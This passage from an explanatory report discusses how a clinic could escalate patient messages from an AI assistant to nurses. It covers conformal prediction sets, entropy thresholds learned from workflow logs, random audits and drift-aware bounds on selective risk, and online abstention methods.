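Simulations of escalation usually assume that people decide the escalated cases as they would without AI. The clinic's calculation of total errors relied on the same assumption. The assistant would make 100 errors by itself. Escalating 600 messages to a nurse who is wrong on 12% of them when working alone would reduce that total, but if the handover notice raised the nurse's error rate to 14%, the total would be 104. The clinic should therefore measure nurses' errors when they are using the real handover screen. It could also test a more specific notice, such as "The assistant could not rule out an emergency."

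Workload might also matter. Jabbour and colleagues' survey took about 20 minutes and had no queue, so it can't show how well a nurse would do after several hundred messages. The clinic could find out by including messages with known answers in the queue on busy and quiet days.

### Deciding with a set of possible answers

The nurse could see the assistant's plausible set instead of a notice. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of such sets with 450 people. Each participant did one of three tasks. They named an object in a photograph that appeared for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion in an online comment, or classified a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most probable answers, and 50 saw a conformal set, which was larger when the model was less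 certain. The two kinds of list had almost the same coverage.

| | Photographs | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets containing the right answer | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Average size of a conformal set | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Model's top answer is right | 83% | 67% | 91% |

People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three fixed suggestions in all three tasks, and more accurate than people with no help. On emotions, average accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three suggestions. Conformal sets clearly saved time only on names.

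The sets helped most when they contained a single answer. A follow-up on emotions used larger sets, averaging 2.77 answers instead of 2.49, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on sets of any given size, but fewer of the sets had just one answer.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two imaginary users who help interpret these figures. An expert verifier always finds the right answer if it is in the set, while a random guesser picks a member of the set at random. The three suggestions for emotions included the right answer about 94% of the time, so the verifier would score 94% and the guesser 31%. The real participants scored 55%. At least 85% of their mistakes therefore happened when the right answer was among the suggestions, so better coverage could have prevented few of their mistakes.

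The model alone also beat the people it was helping on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, its top answer was right 67% of the time, 8 percentage points more than people using conformal sets. These are averages over all questions, whereas an escalation system would send people only the hard ones. But people without help also did worse on the questions where the model's sets were large. The clinic therefore can't assume that its nurses will do well on the questions its assistant handles poorly.

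In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) ran a large online experiment that compared conformal sets with the model's top answer alone, a comparison Cresswell and colleagues didn't make. On easy images, people with conformal sets were no more accurate, and sometimes less accurate, than people who saw one answer or a fixed number of answers. The sets, especially small ones, gave some advantage on images unlike the model's training data. But ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee coverage for images that differ from the calibration cases, so the sets may help most where their stated coverage is least reliable.

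### Where people depart from the max-min rule

Max-min would not have helped most of these participants choose an answer. A right answer earned a bonus and a wrong one earned nothing, so when the set held two or more answers, the worst case for each was earning nothing. Participants had to judge which answer was most likely. Hullman and colleagues argue that this difficulty is general, because no single way of using a prediction set is best unless the person wants to maximize the worst-case outcome.

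In the clinic, a nurse might learn that the assistant has ruled out neither an emergency nor a harmless cause. If the nurse can call an ambulance, book an appointment or give self-care advice, max-min selects the appointment, which scores at least 4 in both states. But if the nurse reads the message and puts the chance of a harmless cause at 95%, self-care advice averages 9.5 points and the appointment 6.85. Giving the advice is reasonable if the 95% is accurate, but it loses the guaranteed minimum of 4 because it scores 0 in an emergency.

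People can also choose an answer outside the set. In the emotions task, participants with conformal sets chose from inside them 92% of the time, exactly the stated coverage. They may have recognized when a set was wrong, but choosing outside the set on a random 8% of questions would produce the same figure.

The wording on the screen may have led participants to trust some sets too much. Participants read, "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" the options listed. But 92% was the average over all questions, and the coverage of large sets could have been lower. Hullman and colleagues warn against applying the average to individual conformal sets and note that some applied research makes this mistake. The clinic could tell its nurses that lists like this one contain the right answer for about 92 messages in 100.

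Hullman and colleagues also object to judging decisions only by how often they turn out right. A doctor who follows up a possible melanoma has made a good decision even if the patient turns out to have psoriasis, because missing a melanoma would be much worse. The same objection applies to the accuracy figures from the breathing cases. Withholding predictions raised accuracy from 50% to 55%, but it left missed treatments at 42%, so patients whose pneumonia went untreated were no better off than if the system had given a wrong prediction. Jabbour and colleagues note that missed treatments may do more harm than unnecessary ones.

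### What workflow logs can show

An organization can look for work to automate in its own records before it installs an agent. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, did this with a multinational company's log of 251,734 purchases. It contained about 1.6 million steps, such as creating an order or recording an invoice. Their method has four stages:

1. Describe each situation by the latest step, the type of item, the rule for checking invoices, the amount of money, and whether a person or a program acted. This gave 668 situations.
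2. Count how often each possible next step followed each situation.
3. Require human review if the log has fewer than 50 examples of the situation, if the money at stake is above a limit, or if the entropy of the next step is too high.
4. Count the steps, and the complete purchases, that need no review.

With an entropy limit of 2 bits, 72.2% of steps needed no review, but only 49.6% of purchases could run from start to finish without any, because one step that needs review is enough to bring a person into a purchase. With a limit of 1.5 bits, the figures were 53.3% and 7.1%. In the most recent fifth of the log, situations with an entropy between the two limits accounted for only 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of purchases passed through at least one of them.

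These percentages show which steps pass the test, not whether the agent gets them right. Four equally common next steps have an entropy of exactly 2 bits, so an agent could pass the test even if its best guess would match the log only a quarter of the time. Pal and Bhattacharya built a simple agent from the first 80% of purchases and tested it on the rest. The agent always chose the most common next step. With the limit at 2 bits, it matched the log on 63.7% of the steps it took without review. No step needed review in 42.3% of purchases, but only 16.1% of all purchases both needed no review and matched the log at every step. About 62% of the unreviewed purchases therefore contained at least one mismatch.

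Lowering the limit to 1.5 bits raised the share of purchases without an unreviewed mismatch from 49.6% to 55.6%, but also raised the average number of reviews per purchase from 2.26 to 3.02. The calculation counts every reviewed step as correct, so the real benefit would be smaller if reviewers made mistakes.

To make this trade-off, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose subtracting the costs of computing, retries, review and ordinary failures from the value of the completed work. They cap severe errors separately, so that no saving can justify exceeding the caps. Dividing value by costs instead would favour systems that do very little. Suppose each correct result is worth $1. A system that correctly completes 20% of requests at 1 cent per request produces $20 of value per dollar spent, while one that completes 90% at 10 cents per request produces only $9. After subtracting costs,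 the first earns 19 cents per request and the second 80 cents. Abbas and colleagues also want developers to report how many cases their systems escalate.

A log contains only what followed the step that someone took, so it can't show whether a mismatch was a mistake. The agent's step might have worked just as well as the one in the log, or it might have caused a loss. If the clinic's nurses had always given dizzy patients over 80 an appointment, its records, however many there were, couldn't show whether self-care advice would have been safe for them.

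Variation in a log doesn't always mean that a decision is difficult. If two next steps are equally good, employees may choose each about half the time. The entropy is then 1 bit, and a system with a strict entropy limit would send the case for review even though both choices are robust answers.

A low count of how often people stop or correct a working agent is also hard to interpret, because the agent may make few mistakes or its supervisors may have stopped looking for them. Neither the purchase log nor the experiments with clinicians show whether a working system's errors stayed within a limit promised beforehand. To find out, the clinic has to check answers that nobody questioned.

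### Why escalated cases can't verify the rest

Nurses decide how to handle every escalated message, so the clinic can easily compare their decisions with what the assistant would have done. But the comparison provides no information about the messages the assistant answered.

Suppose two assistants escalate the same 600 of 1,000 messages and would have answered the same 80 of those incorrectly. Of the 400 messages each one answers, the first gets 4 wrong, a selective risk of 1%, and the second gets 100 wrong, a selective risk of 25%. The nurses' records are identical for both, so the clinic can't tell the assistants apart from those records alone. To estimate selective risk from them, it would have to assume a link between errors on escalated messages and errors on answered ones, which is the assumption it needs to test.

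Complaints can miss bad advice, because a patient who received it may go elsewhere or never learn that it was wrong. The clinic needs to audit a random sample of answered messages, including those where the assistant was very confident. The auditor should also decide what each patient needed before reading the assistant's reply. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians made more mistakes after seeing a wrong prediction, so an auditor who reads a wrong reply first may well approve it.

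### A limit that holds at every check

A threshold calibrated on last year's messages can fail if a new group of patients starts using the service. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* deals with such changes by auditing recent cases at random and calculating a new upper bound on selective risk at each check:

1. Take a window of recent messages, leaving out those whose right answers the clinic doesn't know yet.
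2. Draw n of them at random, with every message in the window equally likely, whether the assistant answered or escalated it.
3. Find the right answer for each. Let m be the share of the sample that the assistant answered wrongly, and k the share that it answered.
4. Calculate a margin for chance, r = √( ln(π²n² / 6δₜ) / 2n ).
5. The bound is (m + r) / (k − r). If k − r is below a minimum answer rate chosen in advance, divide by that minimum instead.
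6. If the bound is above the permitted risk, stop answering and hand cases over until a repair, such as retraining the model, brings it back down.

In the formula, δₜ is the chance of failure allowed for each of the two estimates at check t. One suitable choice is 3δ/(π²t²), which shrinks quickly enough to keep the total chance of failure at or below δ, however many checks the clinic makes. The margin also allows for every possible sample size, so the clinic can look at the results and decide to label more messages without invalidating the bound.

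The proof requires the draw to be random and independent of the right answers nobody has seen yet, and the true answer rate to be at least the chosen minimum. It doesn't assume that new messages resemble old ones. The bound covers only the messages in the window. If labels take a month to arrive, a problem that started last week won't show up yet.

The margin is also very wide. Suppose the clinic audits 400 messages each week, with δ = 5%, and always finds that the assistant answered 40% of messages and got 5% of its answers wrong. The table compares the published bound with two simpler versions the clinic could use.

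| Method | Bound at the first check | Bound at the 52nd check |
|---|---|---|
| Published bound, 400 messages of any kind | 64% | 87% |
| Same kind of margin, 400 answered messages | 19% | 22% |
| Exact binomial bound, 400 answered messages | 7.5% | 11% |

The published bound is weak here because the assistant never answered 240 of the 400 audited messages. It also includes a margin for error in estimating the answer rate, which the clinic could calculate exactly from its own records. Sampling only answered messages avoids both problems. The exact bound requires the clinic to fix the sample size before each audit, but that seems a minor restriction for a limit of 11% instead of 22%.

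The controller performed well in tests on streams of images whose source changed over time, with a permitted risk of 20% and labels that arrived 50 steps late. On tissue images from different hospitals, its risk never exceeded the limit. Without its bound, the controller exceeded the limit at 7 time steps, and a system that only abstained below a fixed confidence of 60% exceeded it at 14. On a second stream, the full controller exceeded the limit once, compared with 27 times for the fixed threshold. On a third, the controller never exceeded it, and the fixed threshold did so 19 times. The controller's interventions cost about two and a half times as much as using the fixed threshold. The published algorithm uses a simpler bound on errors across all recent cases, so these results are only indirect evidence for the version that measures selective risk.

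### Updating the threshold from feedback

A system can also adjust its threshold after every case. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, designed a method for a chatbot that receives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answers it gives and learns nothing about the questions it declines. It needs no calibration cases:

1. List 1,000 thresholds between 0 and 1, and give them equal weight.
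2. For each new question, draw one threshold at random in proportion to the weights. Answer if the model's confidence reaches it, and abstain otherwise.
3. Assign a loss of 0 to a right answer, almost 1 to a wrong answer, and slightly more than α to abstaining, where α is the target for selective risk.
4. Apply this loss to every threshold that would have led to the same action. If the confidence was 0.8 and the system answered, every threshold up to 0.8 would also have answered. If it abstained, the result applies only to thresholds above 0.8.
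5. Divide the loss by the probability of getting this information, plus a small constant for stability. If thresholds up to 0.8 held a quarter of the weight, the loss from an answer counts about four times, to make up for the occasions when the system would have abstained and learned nothing about them.
6. Reduce the weight of each threshold according to its loss, and go on to the next question.

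Step 4 makes the method practical. A standard algorithm that learned only about the threshold it had drawn needed far more questions to control the error rate.

The guarantee concerns *excess errors*, the number of wrong answers beyond α times the number of answers given. A system that always abstained would have none. Lee and colleagues prove that their method's total loss is never much higher than that of the best single threshold, which also limits its excess errors. Over T questions, the excess grows at most in proportion to √T, so the excess per question shrinks towards zero as T grows. This holds even if an adversary chooses each question after seeing the system's earlier decisions, but not its current one. The proof assumes feedback on every answer.

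This guarantee takes a long time to become useful. For a clinic with 30,000 messages, a 40% answer rate and α = 5%, the published formula guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that the selective risk is below about 23%.

The measured results were much closer to the target. Lee and colleagues mixed an easier and a harder set of quiz questions and set α to 10%. The table shows the selective risk for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 60,000 questions.

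| Share of harder questions | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds mixed throughout | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| All the harder questions at the end | 7.2% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |

The 10% target applied only to the stream as a whole, and it mostly held while most of the questions were easier ones. But the selective risk on the harder questions stayed between about 16% and 21% whatever the mixture, compared with 5% to 7% on the easier ones.

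The feedback in these tests came from another language model, which agreed with human graders on 91.7% of about 4,300 answers. The disagreement rate of about 8% is nearly as large as the 10% target, so the true selective risk could differ noticeably from the measured risk. Patients' feedback might be even less reliable, since someone who reads that their dizziness is harmless may rate the answer positively and then have a stroke that night.

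The method also requires sending some low-confidence answers to find out whether they are right. That is acceptable in a quiz, but in the clinic it would mean experimenting on patients. The clinic can learn more safely from escalated messages by comparing the assistant's unsent replies with the patients' eventual diagnoses. For answered messages, random audits can supply the missing results. If the clinic audits one answer in ten, each audited answer should count ten times when the clinic updates the weights, because it also represents nine unaudited answers.
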